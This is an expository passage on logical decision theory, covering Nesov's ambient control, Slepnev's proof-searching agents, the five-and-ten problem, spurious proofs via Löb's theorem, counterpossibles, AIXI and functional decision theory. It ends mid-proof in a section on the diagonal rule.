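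Nesov calls this kind of influence *ambient control*, because the agent does not exert it from any particular place. The agent controls whatever it can show to depend on its decision, and it has to find out where that is as part of deciding. He traces the idea to Yudkowsky's suggestion that a decision might control the world at more points than the agent's actual location. He credits Slepnev with an explicit algorithm that finds the necessary proofs in a version of the prisoner's dilemma.

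But proof is a demanding standard, and an agent in a complicated world may find no moral arguments before it has to act. One of Slepnev's readers proposed letting the agent add an unproved assumption X and prove statements of the form "if X and agent() = 1, then world() = U". The agent would then average the utilities it found for each action, giving more weight to those that needed shorter assumptions. Slepnev pointed out that X could be the statement "false", from which the agent can prove any utility for any action, so the average can't guide its choice.

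### Separate definitions of action and utility

Nesov told a reader of his post that the world program would soon become "preference" and would no longer have to be a program, and he made this change in October 2010. The agent now reasons in a standard mathematical theory, such as set theory or Peano arithmetic, which gives axioms for the whole numbers. Nesov adds two symbols to that theory, A for the agent's actual action and U for the utility that actually results. A separate set of axioms defines each symbol, and Nesov calls the definition of U "preference". The simplest way to define A is to transcribe the agent's program into the language of the theory, and one can define U by transcribing the world program. The axioms for A generally do not mention U, and the axioms for U do not mention A.

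A moral argument now has the form "A = X ⇒ U = Y", where X must come from a given list of possible actions and Y from a given list of possible utilities. The lists are necessary because the agent must be able to act on the arguments it finds. "A = A ⇒ U = U" is easy to prove, but the agent cannot follow the instruction "do A" because it does not yet know which action A is.

In most decision theories, the utility of each action is part of the problem or can be calculated from probabilities that are. Nesov's agent has to discover it. He defines a utility function as a function F that meets two requirements:

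- the agent can prove that F(A) = U; and
- for each possible action X, the agent can prove that F(X) equals some particular possible utility.

In Newcomb's problem, F(1) is 1,000,000 and F(2) is 1,000. Requiring that F(A) = U is not enough, because a function that always returns U meets that requirement but is useless. The function world3() also meets it, since world3(A) = U. But to prove the value of world3(1), the agent would have to prove what agent2() returns, which is as hard as proving what it will decide. It can prove only that world3(2) is $1,000 more than world3(1). The definition therefore rules out world3(), the function that misled the agent earlier.

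There can be only one utility function over the possible actions, provided the agent cannot derive a contradiction from any of them. If F and G both met the requirements but differed for some action X, the agent could prove that A = X implies both U = F(X) and U = G(X), which is a contradiction. A full set of proved moral arguments can replace the original axioms for U, because together with the axioms for A they determine the same value. The agent began with separate descriptions of its action and its utility and now has a description of how its utility depends on its action.

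The agent has to work with the definitions of A and U rather than their values. In Newcomb's problem, the values might be A = 1 and U = 1,000,000, but the agent can't tell from these what U would be if A were 2. Knowing the value of A could also be harmful. Suppose the agent proves that A = 2 while it is still looking for moral arguments. It can then prove that A = 1 implies U = 100,000, because a false statement implies anything. If 100,000 is higher than the utility in any of its other moral arguments, the agent does action 1, which contradicts its proof that A = 2.

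Learning the utility too early can cause the same problem. Suppose the agent knows that U = 1,000 and then proves that A = 1 implies U = 500. A = 1 then implies a contradiction, and so it also implies U = 100,000. The agent again does action 1, which means its theory proves the contradiction. So if its theory is consistent, an agent built this way cannot prove its own action in time to use the result. An outsider could run the agent's program to the end and write up the run as a proof that A = 1. That proof also exists in the agent's own theory, but the agent has to stop searching before finding it.

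The same limitation explains how the agent can consider actions that it will not take. If it is going to take one box, its axioms imply that "U = 1,000" is false, so the hypothetical world in which it takes both boxes and gets $1,000 is inconsistent. But the agent does not find the inconsistency. Suppose it proved both that A = 2 implies U = 1,000 and that A = 2 implies U = 2,000. Then A = 2 would imply every utility, including one higher than any other action offered, and given time to prove this the agent would choose action 2. Its axioms would then imply that U equals both 1,000 and 2,000, which is a contradiction. As long as the axioms are consistent, each action appears to have a single coherent outcome.

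Nesov suggests that a merely possible world is only something the agent reconstructs from the definition of the actual one, so the statement of a decision problem does not have to include it or give it its own utility. A commenter on Slepnev's post noted that the argument guarantees that the theorem the agent acts on will come true, but does not similarly show what would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise. The commenter doubted that "what would have happened otherwise" had a clear meaning beyond the fact that the agent found a certain proof.

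Since U needs only a definition, it could stand for a feature of any mathematical structure, whether or not a program computes it. Nesov concluded that in principle nothing is exempt from ambient control, although many definitions have the same value whatever a given agent does. Some readers found this too broad. One said that whether he has an odd or even number of eyes open is a function of him, but that he would not say he controls it unless, for instance, a lamp lit up depending on the number. Nesov answered that a notion of control is meant to present the consequences of possible decisions so that the agent can rank them. If an agent can care about abstract facts, the notion has to cover those facts too.

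### Does a well-posed problem already state the dependence?

Ambient control would be unnecessary if every proper decision problem came with a correct account of what depends on the choice. A LessWrong contributor argued for this in 2011, in a discussion of a problem called "agent simulates predictor", in which the agent has more computing power than its predictor. The contributor wanted to keep three things apart:

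- a strategy, which takes the information available at some point and returns a decision;
- a world, which takes a strategy and returns an outcome; and
- a decision theory, which takes a description of a world and returns a strategy.

The world may use the strategy any number of times, for example once for a prediction and once for the real choice, but it may not refer to the agent's decisions in any other way. For Newcomb's problem, with a strategy s that always returns the same number, the world would be box(s) + extra(s), which depends on the agent's decisions only through s. On this view, Nesov's three programs are badly written functions. Their references to the agent are hidden parameters, and mixing these with an ordinary parameter, as world3() does, is bound to cause confusion. The contributor also thought that decision theory could not have correct answers without some restriction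 of this kind, because for any theory, however ridiculous, one could invent a problem that only that theory would win. One problem to exclude would be a prize of one dollar for agents whose source code is a prime number.

Nesov asked how anyone could tell whether a world program obeyed the rule. The contributor suggested giving it to a compiler, which reports an error if a program uses a name that it never defines. But a compiler that checks names can miss dependence. Nesov described a copy of the agent's code with every symbol renamed, scrambled and run inside several layers of simulated computers. This copy would be hidden in a world program that also contained a planet and a few billion people. The program would never mention the agent, but its output would still depend on what the agent decides. The contributor replied that this was not allowed, because whoever writes the world does so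 before the strategy exists. Nesov pointed out that one can copy an agent's code without knowing which strategy it will produce.

One could require descriptions that clearly hide nothing, such as a table listing the outcome of every strategy. Nesov thought this requirement too restrictive for an agent that has to deal with the actual world. Such a table also leaves open whether the process that produced it depended on the agent's decision.

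The contributor was right that an agent with the correct function needs only ordinary maximisation, and Nesov agreed. But the agent still has to find that function, unless someone supplies it, as the author of a textbook problem can. An agent deciding what to do in the world has only the description of the world it has put together, which may contain other agents' predictions of the agent in forms it does not recognise. UDT is meant for this case, so assuming that the function is available leaves out the problem of finding it.

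The contributor's concern about unfair problems is better founded, though it mainly concerns how to judge a decision theory. An agent that encounters the prime-number prize can correctly conclude that its choice makes no difference. But designers who want to show that their agent does well in general need to restrict the problems they consider, because a world program that inspects the agent's source code could single out any algorithm and penalise it. Slepnev accepted that his algorithm is optimal only when the world depends on nothing about the agent except its output.

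### "It is already determined"

Nesov's account also faces a more basic objection. If the code of world2() fixes its output, that output was already settled before the agent started to think, so the agent seems to have nothing left to control.

The complaint applies equally to ordinary physical action. A deterministic world program that contains a light switch also has no parameters, and its code fixes whether the bulb is on at the end. If the agent therefore has no control over the opaque box, it has no control over the bulb either. The view that nobody controls anything in a deterministic world is an objection to choice under determinism in general, so it gives no reason to accept physical influence and reject logical influence.

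In both cases, the output is fixed partly by what the agent decides. Nesov observes that the environment already reflects the decision the agent will reach. The agent normally doesn't know that decision beforehand and reaches it by deliberating. He also thinks determinism makes control possible. If the definition of U did not fix its value given the agent's action, settling the action would not settle the utility. This requires only that a definition determine what it defines. The events in the world that the definition describes may be random.

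So when the agent proves that returning 1 implies an output of $1,000,000 from world2() and then returns 1, it establishes that the output was $1,000,000 all along, rather than changing it from another value. A comment on Slepnev's post describes decision-making as a "lack of logical transparency", meaning that an agent cannot see everything its axioms imply. If it could, it would already know its own action and have nothing to deliberate about. Another commenter proposed a test for what such an agent could do. If only its judgement that 1 is better stops it from returning 2, then returning 2 is one of its options, even though it is certain not to take it.

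An observer might prove the same implications as the agent. If the observer then learned that the agent returns 1, it could infer that the opaque box is full, but it would not control the box's contents, because its reasoning doesn't affect what agent() returns. So to have ambient control, an agent must be able to draw inferences from a decision and must also produce that decision through its own reasoning.

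It is harder to say exactly which facts an agent controls. Nesov's moral arguments are limited to what the agent can prove before it acts. An agent that fails to prove that agent2() equals agent() will not find that it controls the prediction, even though the prediction always matches its choice. Saying that the agent controls the prediction without knowing it requires a standard of dependence beyond the agent's own proofs. In 2016, the researcher Andrew Critch put "Defining logical control" first in *Abstract open problems in AI alignment, v.0.1*, a list he wrote for mathematicians, logicians and computer scientists.

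## Circular reasoning about one's own choice

To work out what depends on its choice, an agent must reason about a world that contains the agent itself. Its self-knowledge then becomes part of its evidence about its options, which can lead it to misjudge them even when every step of its reasoning is valid.

### Treating a choice as evidence of its own merit

The computer scientist Gary Drescher gave a very simple example, which appears in Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009). An agent can take any of the actions A1, A2 and so on up to An, and each action Ai is worth exactly i. The agent knows some facts about the world and about itself, draws inferences from them, and takes whichever action implies the facts it likes best. It considers A7 and correctly values it at 7. Then it turns to A6:

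1. Suppose I choose A6.
2. I always choose an action that is worth at least as much as any other.
3. A7 is available and is worth 7.
4. So A6 is worth at least 7.

But A6 is worth 6. The inference is valid, and the contradiction shows only that the agent will not choose A6. That doesn't help an agent that is still trying to work out what A6 would be worth if chosen, and the figure it has derived is too high.

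According to Yudkowsky, someone who learned that the agent had chosen A6 over A7 should conclude that A6 had the higher expected utility. An agent that is still comparing its options should not draw that conclusion from supposing that it chooses A6, because it would be using the choice as evidence about the reasons for the choice. He adds that an agent may have to block such inferences just to avoid an infinite regress, in which it models its own output in order to decide what to output.

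Drescher replied that he had meant the example to show that anyone who reasons about what would happen if something were different must specify what to hold fixed, and that each way of doing so gives "if" a different meaning. The agent in his example holds fixed the fact that it maximises utility and lets the value of A6 change. It should have held the value of A6 fixed and allowed that it might not maximise utility.

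LessWrong's *5-and-10* describes the same mistake with banknotes. An agent choosing between $5 and $10 supposes that it takes the $5, remembers that it always takes the larger sum, and concludes that $5 must be more than $10. The entry calls this one version of the "five-and-ten problem". The name also covers a failure that is much harder to spot. It arises in agents that choose by searching for proofs, without assuming that their choices are good.

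### Slepnev's proof-search agent

The agent in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* collects machine-checkable proofs, up to a fixed maximum length, of statements of the form

agent() = A ⇒ world() = U,

and returns the action A with the highest utility U. It doesn't stop at the first such proof, but compares utilities only when it has reached the limit. If it has found no such proof at all, Slepnev suggests that it could return a random action or zero. The search always ends, even if the world program contains two copies of the agent, because the agent proves things about the programs instead of running them.

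Nesov borrowed his world() from Slepnev's program for Newcomb's problem, in which agent() appears in both the prediction and the payout. Replacing agent() with 2 in both places gives 0 + 1,000, and replacing it with 1 gives 1,000,000 + 0. The proofs of these results are short and use only the code of the world program, so the agent finds them without analysing its own code and takes one box.

The agent also has its own source code, but Slepnev explained in the comments why it is difficult for the agent to prove during the search that it will return 1. It would have to prove that the search will not find a theorem promising more than $1,000,000 for action 2. An inconsistent proof system could produce such a theorem, so the agent would need to prove that its own system is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind can do so. One of Slepnev's readers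 wrote out a full argument that the agent takes one box, and another wondered why the agent couldn't use it too. The argument assumes that the proof system is consistent, which an outsider can do, but the agent would have to prove it.

### Knowing the answer too early

This ignorance protects the agent. Once it has proved that it does not take action 2, a statement such as

agent() = 2 ⇒ world() = 1,000,000,000

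is a theorem too, because a false statement implies anything. Logicians call the general principle, that everything follows from a contradiction, *explosion*.

A reader of Slepnev's post ran into this by trying to restate the agent as a set of axioms. With A for the action, W for the payoff and the numbering used above, the restatement amounts to this:

1. A = 1 ⇒ W = 1,000,000.
2. A = 2 ⇒ W = 1,000.
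3. If one action implies a higher payoff than another, the agent does not take the other.

From these it follows that A ≠ 2, so the agent takes one box, which seems right. But another commenter kept going:

4. A ≠ 2 (from 1, 2 and 3).
5. A = 2 ⇒ W = 1,000,000,000 (from 4).
6. A ≠ 1 (from 1, 5 and 3).

The agent has to take one of the two actions, so the axioms contradict each other. The first reader objected that an agent should be able to know that it maximises utility. The other commenter agreed that it can, but said that it must not use this knowledge to work out how the outcome depends on its decision. The decision has to remain unknown until the agent has worked out that dependence.

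This failure is easy to confuse with that of Drescher's agent because Axiom 3 is the same belief that misled that agent. Drescher's agent supposed that it would choose A6 and used the belief to infer a value for A6. Here the belief is harmful because it lets the agent infer its action before it has finished rating the alternatives. Any other source of the same information would be just as harmful. For example, if a reliable predictor told the agent that it was going to take one box, the agent could prove anything about taking two, even if it had no belief about how well it chooses.

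Slepnev's agent, like Nesov's, chooses the action with the largest utility it finds. If it proved early in its search that it would not take some action, it would go on to take that action, refuting the proof. An agent that acts on the first theorem it finds about each action lacks this protection, because that theorem may assign the action a very low utility.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent may take a $5 note or a $10 note and cares only about the money. The world program U returns the value of whichever note the agent A takes, so U = 5 if A = 5 and U = 10 if A = 10. *Embedded Agency* considers an agent that spends a long time searching for a proof of some statement of the form

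(A = 5 ⇒ U = x) and (A = 10 ⇒ U = y), with x greater than y,

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If the agent finds such a proof, it takes the $5. If it does not, it takes the $10. It is hard to see how a sound proof system could contain a proof that the $5 is the better choice, so this agent seems certain to take the $10. In fact, if it searches for long enough, it always takes the $5.

The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let □P mean "P is provable" in some standard theory, such as Peano arithmetic. Löb's theorem states that if the theory can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P. In symbols,

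□(□P → P) → □P.

By Löb's theorem, the theory can prove □P → P only if it can also prove P. This may be surprising, since □P → P means only that if the theory proves P, then P is true.

Löb's theorem requires that the theory prove □P → P, not just that □P → P be true. A puzzle in *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* depends on overlooking this. There is no proof that 2 = 1, so "if 2 = 1 is provable, then 2 = 1" is true, and Löb's theorem seems to imply that 2 = 1. But the conditional is true only because no proof of 2 = 1 exists, and a consistent theory cannot prove that it has no proof of 2 = 1, so the theorem does not apply.

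It does apply to the agent. Let P be the statement "(A = 5 ⇒ U = 5) and (A = 10 ⇒ U = 0)". The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. The agent searches for long enough to find a proof of P, unless it finds another proof of the required form first.
3. Either way, it takes the $5, so A = 5.
4. The world program then returns 5, so "A = 5 ⇒ U = 5" is true.
5. A = 10 is false, so "A = 10 ⇒ U = 0" is true.
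6. Both halves of P are true, so P is true.
7. Steps 1 to 6 rely only on the code of the two programs, so the theory can carry them out. It therefore proves □P → P.
8. By Löb's theorem, the theory proves P.
9. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

The proof of P is a *spurious proof*, a valid proof that an action has bad consequences, whose conclusion is true only because the proof stops the agent from taking that action. The agent has proved that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing. This is vacuously true because the agent takes the $5, and it takes the $5 because it has proved this. "A = 10 ⇒ U = 10" is also true and has a much more obvious proof, but this agent does not search for it. More time would not help, because the agent has not made an error that it could discover.

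Neither of the earlier explanations fits this case. The agent never assumes that it chooses well, so it cannot be treating its choice as evidence that the choice is good. It also starts with no information about what it will do. The proof that makes it take the $5 also makes it provable that it does not take the $10. Telling the agent less about its own good judgement, or keeping predictors away from it, would therefore not solve the problem.

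Step 2 requires one proof to be enough to determine what the agent does. Slepnev's 2010 agent avoids this circular reasoning because it would keep searching after finding a proof of P, find the theorem "A = 10 ⇒ U = 10" and take the $10. To show that it takes the $5, one would have to show that no proof exists that taking the $10 yields more than $5, and the agent cannot establish that sort of claim about its own search.

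*Embedded Agency* admits to having "slightly cheated" by building an agent that takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 otherwise. A less lopsided agent would look for any pair of theorems about the two notes and take the better note. If it tried short proofs first, it would take the $10, because the world program is simple. But suppose the world program reached the same results by a long and complicated calculation. The natural proof would have to follow the calculation, which would make it much longer. The spurious proof could skip the calculation and stay about the same length, so the agent could easily find it first.

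### How knowledge of the search order does harm

In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) worked out exactly what such an agent has to know about itself for the argument to succeed. His agent can use an oracle to check whether any given statement is provable. For each action, it goes through the possible utilities in a fixed order and records the first one that provably follows from the action. It then takes the action with the highest recorded utility, breaking ties by a fixed rule.

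He proved that the recorded utility for an action is always either the true one or the first on the list. If the agent can prove a false utility for an action as well as the true one, it can prove that it does not take that action. It can then prove every utility for that action, so the oracle answers yes to the first one on the list.

This agent now chooses between the two notes. Each list runs 0, 5, 10, and ties go to the $5. Suppose it is provable that the agent does not take the $10. Then the agent records 0 for the $10. It records 0 or 5 for the $5, which is at least as good, so it takes the $5. This reasoning can be carried out within the theory, so the theory proves "if it is provable that the agent does not take the $10, then the agent does not take the $10". By Löb's theorem, the theory proves that the agent does not take the $10. So the agent records 0 for the $10 and takes the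 $5.

If ties go to the $10 instead, the same argument with the notes swapped yields a proof that the agent does not take the $5. The agent then records 0 for the $5 and takes the $10, which is the right choice, but its reasoning is bad. The tie-breaking rule should not matter, since the notes are worth different amounts, but it determines which one the agent takes.

Both arguments infer from the existence of a proof that the agent will act on it. This inference is valid only because the agent knows the order in which it asks its questions. Otherwise, it could not tell whether it would record 0 for the $10 or some other provable figure. Benson-Tilsen concludes that this kind of self-knowledge is dangerous. His result shows that the five-and-ten problem is less general than it may first appear, though an agent with its own source code would normally know how it searches.

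### Valid proofs from a biased source

The mathematician Benja Fallenstein first noticed that spurious proofs cause trouble for UDT. Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2012), gave a concrete example in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, in which the agent gets its proof from another program. The world program pays 5 for action 1 and 10 for any other action. The agent checks the proof it receives. If the proof is valid and shows that some action *a* leads to a payoff of *u*, and that not taking *a* leads to at most *u*, the agent takes *a*. Otherwise it works out what to do by itself.

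The other program, Q, goes through all possible proofs in search of one for this statement, X:

If the agent takes action 1, the payoff is 5, and if it does not, the payoff is at most 5.

Suppose X is provable. Then Q finds a proof and passes it to the agent, which checks it and takes action 1. The payoff is 5, so the first half of X is true, and the second half is true because its "if" part is false. The theory can carry out this reasoning, so X is provable by Löb's theorem. The agent takes action 1 and gets 5 instead of 10. (Slepnev needed a program that searches for the proof because a proof supplied directly would have had to contain a complete copy of itself.)

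The agent checked the proof properly, and X is true. Slepnev concluded that an agent cannot rely on a source of arguments merely because all of its arguments are valid, since valid arguments can lead the agent to choose any action. Nesov explained in a comment why Q is dangerous. A normal search would accept the natural proof that action 2 is better, whereas Q ignores it and keeps searching for a specific proof. Because the agent acts on whatever Q finds, Q's selectiveness is enough to guarantee that such a proof exists.

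An agent could also mislead itself in this way by accident. Slepnev imagined adding a long calculation to the world program before it pays out the 10, and an agent that starts with the actions likely to have the shortest proofs. That order seems sensible because it saves time, but it would favour the spurious proof. If the long calculation ended in a payoff of 0 instead of 10, the agent might still choose action 1 because of the spurious proof, and an observer might not notice anything wrong, since action 1 really would be best.

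### Is the word "if" to blame?

A commenter on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* is less worried about spurious proofs, arguing that they are a problem only because people have substituted the "if" of logic for the "if" in "what would happen if I did this?". The substitution lets people reuse existing proof systems, but the commenter considers its limits unsurprising and thinks an alternative should not be especially hard to find.

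The diagnosis is right for spurious proofs. Step 5 of the five-and-ten argument works only because a conditional with a false first part counts as true, and nobody would ordinarily accept "if I took the $10, I would get nothing" on those grounds. But a different reading of "if" does not automatically solve Drescher's problem. One would still have to say whether the agent keeps assuming that it maximises utility when it supposes that it chooses A6.

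A replacement may also be hard to find. For a deterministic agent that takes the $5 to have taken the $10 instead, its program would have to give an output that it does not give, which is logically impossible. The agent therefore needs *counterpossibles*, conditionals whose "if" part is logically impossible, and it needs some of them to be true and others false. Soares and Fallenstein argue that a decision theory for agents embedded in their environments must include an account of counterpossibles. *Embedded Agency* points out that most existing accounts of counterfactual reasoning do not cover them.

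### The same trouble with probabilities

An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs can still know too much about its own choice. In the probabilistic version of UDT that Benson-Tilsen describes, the agent rates a policy by conditioning on the statement that its algorithm always follows that policy. If the agent knows enough about its own beliefs, it may be able to deduce that it will not follow some policy *f*, and so assign probability zero to following it.

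Conditioning on *f* would mean dividing by zero, as it does for an EDT agent that is certain of its choice, so the expected utility of *f* is undefined and the probabilistic agent can't sensibly compare it with the alternatives. A proof-searching agent in this position can't make a sensible comparison either, because it can prove every payoff for the rejected option.

No physical agent can be certain of what it will do, if only because its hardware might fail. This small uncertainty makes the division possible but does not make the answer reasonable. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that is confident it will take the left path. It might go right if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, but then it would be insane and many other things would go wrong.

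Suppose the chance that damage makes it go right is ε, and the chance that it goes right while undamaged is δ. Then

P(damaged | right) = ε / (ε + δ).

If an undamaged agent never goes right, δ is zero and this probability is 1, however small ε is. Even if δ is one in a billion, an ε of one in a million makes the probability about 99.9%. The agent therefore judges the right-hand path by what would happen to a broken agent that took it. If this is why it always goes left, the rating is self-reinforcing, since an undamaged agent never goes right and δ stays near zero. Uncertainty about the problem does not help much either. An agent that is only 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still reason spuriously about the case in which it does.

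Self-fulfilling ratings also occur in logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by simulating a market in which traders bet on them. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a trader that spends all its wealth on bets about what will happen if the agent takes each action. Its bets are accurate for one action and wrong for the other, and it has enough money to move the market's estimates to match them. The agent relies on those estimates and takes the first action. Bets about the other action are void unless the agent takes it, so the trader loses nothing. The trader can repeat this in the next round, and the agent never tries the action that would bankrupt the trader.

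## Ways of separating the agent from the world it reasons about

An agent needs self-knowledge to notice that a predictor or a copy is running its code, so it can't avoid these failures by knowing nothing about itself. It must be able to suppose that it takes some action and work out what depends on that action, without the supposition changing its reasons for choosing. *Factoring out the agent* means representing its choice separately from the rest of the world to make this possible.

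A simple problem shows how proposals for separating the agent from the world it reasons about differ. An agent and its exact copy are in separate rooms. Each can either keep a $5 note or have a $10 note sent to the other. The agent cares only about how much money it ends up with.

| | Copy keeps | Copy sends |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent keeps** | $5 | $15 |
| **Agent sends** | $0 | $10 |

The world program adds $5 if the agent keeps and $10 if the copy sends. The copy does whatever the agent does, so the agent gets $5 if it keeps and $10 if it sends. This is the five-and-ten problem again, except that the $10 depends on the copy's action.

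A method can go wrong by letting the agent draw conclusions about its own reasons from the supposition that it acts a certain way. The agent might infer, like Drescher's agent, that keeping must be worth at least $10 if it keeps, or it might accept a spurious proof that sending is worth nothing. A method can also separate the agent from the world too much, by holding the copy's choice fixed while the agent's own choice varies. If the copy sends an amount *c*, keeping then looks worth 5 + *c* and sending only *c*, so the agent keeps its note and gets $5.

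### An agent outside its world

The simplest way to keep an agent's choice out of its model of the world is to put the agent outside the world. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, works this way. It considers every program that could take its actions as input and return its observations and rewards. It discards the programs that don't fit its experience, gives more weight to shorter ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. The action enters each program from outside, like the parameter in Nesov's world3(action). None of the programs describes how AIXI chose the action, so AIXI learns nothing about its own reasons by supposing it.

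The drawback is that AIXI cannot recognise a copy of itself, because it considers only computable worlds and its own calculation is not computable. In the small problem, it could represent the copy only as some other program, and if that program's gift does not depend on the input, AIXI keeps the $5. It might still learn to send after many rounds of trying both actions, because a short program that returns $10 for "send" and $5 for "keep" would fit its record well. That program would give AIXI the right payoffs without representing the copy responsible for them.

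AIXI also needs a perfect boundary between itself and everything else, which no physical agent has. In the 2009 discussion of Drescher's example, Yudkowsky pointed out that the inside of a computer exerts a gravitational pull on its surroundings, and that this pull depends on transistors whose values the computer has not yet calculated. He added that an agent with a perfect boundary and complete knowledge of the world beyond it would have no use for causal graphs, but could still convince itself that A6 was worth more than A7. This warning applies to any agent that has beliefs about its own algorithm, but not to AIXI, which has none.

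### Putting a constant in place of the algorithm

Dai addressed Drescher's problem by writing it as a world program. The program calls S on the input "the value of action Ai is simply i" and then looks up the value of the action S returns. To evaluate A6, S computes what the program would do if "return A6" replaced S, and gets 6. Dai remarked that S is "simply not programmed" to infer anything from the fact that it would choose A6.

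In the small problem, S occurs twice, once for the agent and once for the copy. Replacing both with "return keep" gives 5 + 0, and replacing both with "return send" gives 0 + 10. Substitution therefore preserves the link between the two players. It also keeps the reasons for the choice out of the calculation, because it removes the code that contained them.

Yudkowsky objected that an agent would still have to "factor out" its logical uncertainty, or it might treat the supposed choice of A6 as evidence that A6 was better. He used the assassination of President Kennedy to illustrate the difference between learning something and supposing it. If we learned that Lee Harvey Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, we would conclude that someone else did, but we do not think that someone else would have done it if Oswald had not. Pearl's graphs represent this difference, so Yudkowsky proposed splitting Dai's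 mathematical intuition into a part that invents a causal graph, which he admitted was "still magic", and a part that recalculates the graph for each possible output.

Dai replied that he did want S to assume temporarily that A6 had the higher expected utility. If another agent very like S is about to make the same decision, S should predict that that agent will also choose A6, and the assumption helps S do so. Once the prediction is complete, the assumption "pops off the stack and goes away". S then calculates the utility of what it has predicted, with no opportunity to conclude that A6 is better.

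Nesov answered that an agent considering A6 should work out what the world would be like with A6 without assuming that such a world exists. A utility maximiser's choice is evidence that the chosen action has the highest utility only if the maximiser really makes that choice. The imagined agent that chooses A6 may not exist, so its choice is not evidence that A6 has the highest utility. Nesov thought that Pearl's method did the same thing by cutting the action off from the agent before setting the action's value.

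Another participant thought the difficulty came from confusing levels. A simulated version of the agent may believe that A6 is best, but the agent running the simulation doesn't have to believe it, just as someone who simulates a sheet of paper with "1 + 1 = 3" written on it doesn't have to accept the sum. Yudkowsky granted that this could work, but said one would have to define exactly which inferences stay inside the simulation and which the agent may use. He wanted rules as precise as Pearl's.

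Dai's procedure is clear when the world program calls S explicitly. But he added that his answer assumed the mathematical intuition would work by substitution, which requires knowing where to substitute. If the copy runs Dai's S′ instead of S, a search for calls to S misses it, as in Nesov's world2(), and the agent compares 5 + *c* with *c*. To solve Drescher's problem, substitution needs a list of the places where the algorithm, or anything equivalent to it, occurs.

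### Surgery on the algorithm's output

Yudkowsky's alternative was to intervene on the output of an algorithm, as Pearl does on a physical action. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, draw the graph for a prisoner's dilemma between two copies. One node, A(), stands for the output of the shared algorithm, and arrows run from it to both players' actions. To evaluate an option, the agent sets A() to that option and recalculates everything downstream. In the small problem, setting A() to "send" changes both actions and gives $10, and setting it to "keep" gives $5. The intervention cuts any arrows leading into A(), so the facts that make one option better than another don't change.

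Functional decision theory (FDT) turns this into a formula. Yudkowsky and Soares write P for the agent's beliefs, G for its graph, x for its observations and V for the utility of the outcome. The agent takes the action *a* that maximises

E( V | do( FDT(P, G, x) = *a* ) ),

where E is the expected value. For comparison, a CDT agent maximises

E( V | do( Act = *a* ), Obs = x ).

The CDT agent intervenes on its physical action and treats its observations as evidence. The FDT agent intervenes on the output of its decision function for the input x. If it observes y instead, it intervenes on a different node, the output for y, and does not otherwise revise the model. FDT appears inside its own definition, but this is harmless because the agent needs only a name for the output, and it can name a number without knowing its value.

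The problem is that the formula can suppose something logically impossible. If a decision function returns "keep" on some input, it cannot return "send" on the same input, just as 6288 + 1048 cannot equal anything but 7336. FDT therefore needs counterpossibles. Ideally, Yudkowsky and Soares would have an operator, true(φ), that changes the agent's beliefs to describe how things would be if the logical statement φ were true. They don't know how to define it, so they require the graph G as an input instead.

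They also consider having the agent ask what would happen if it used a different decision function, which is possible, instead of what would happen if its own function gave a different output. Let *d* be the agent's actual function and *f* one that always sends. In the small problem, the agent imagines running *f* while its copy still runs *d*, so it is back to comparing 5 + *c* with *c*. To preserve the match between itself and its copy, it must suppose that the copy's *d* behaves like *f*, which is also a counterpossible.

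Nobody yet knows how to obtain the graph from a description of the world. Even a causal graph must show the agent's action as a single node. Soares and Fallenstein point out that this may leave out the transistors behind the action, and these can overheat if the agent thinks too hard. The graph for an algorithm must also separate algorithms from the machines that run them. The agent would have to recognise its own algorithm in an opponent whose code is written in another programming language or deliberately scrambled.

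Finding exact copies of the agent would not be enough either. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an opponent that does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. In the small problem, sending would then be worth 0.8 × 10 = $8 and keeping 5 + 0.2 × 10 = $7, so the agent should still send. It should keep if the match falls below 75%. To calculate this, the agent needs a graph in which the opponent's action depends partly on A() and partly on a source of randomness. It is harder still to say what should happen to an algorithm that never refers to the agent but uses an imperfect model of it. A rule for passing changes from one logical fact to another would have to cover such cases, and *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* does not offer one.

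Yudkowsky and Soares call this difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. People can also sometimes notice when others are predicting them. Soares and Fallenstein are less confident, and doubt whether it makes sense to ask which laws of logic a program would break if it returned something other than what it returns.

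The twin prime example shows less than FDT needs, because nobody knows whether the conjecture is true. An FDT agent must still reason sensibly about an output that it could rule out by running its own code. *Two Attempts* has a better example. We can imagine how the internet's cryptography would fail if P equalled NP, that is, if every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly could also be solved quickly. This reasoning would still seem right after a proof that P does not equal NP. However, it seems right because of how we picture the connection between P equalling NP and the failure of cryptography. In formal logic, a false statement implies both that the cryptography fails and that it does not.

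### Taking any action that is provably impossible

Another approach keeps the "if" of ordinary logic and changes the agent so that spurious proofs cannot arise. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, gives the agent an imaginary device that can tell whether any program ever stops. The agent uses it only to check whether a formal theory T, such as Peano arithmetic (PA), proves a given statement. The agent then does the following:

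1. If T proves that the agent does not take some action, it takes that action.
2. Otherwise, for every action *a*, it finds a utility *u* such that T proves "if the agent takes *a*, the utility is *u*". If there is no such proof for some action, it is to "break down and cry because the universe is unfair".
3. It takes the action with the highest utility found.

Step 1 is the *diagonal rule*, which Slepnev also calls playing chicken with the universe. Nesov had stated it explicitly that April, as advice to "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity".

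Slepnev proved that this agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem. The same proof shows that it sends the $10 in the small problem:

1. T proves that keeping implies $5 and that sending implies $10. Both follow from the world program alone, because one can put the supposed action in both places without examining the agent.
2. Suppose T also proved some other figure for one of the actions, for example that sending implies $0.
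3. Sending would then imply both $10 and $0, so T would prove that the agent does not send.
4. By the diagonal rule, the agent would take an action that T had proved it does not take.
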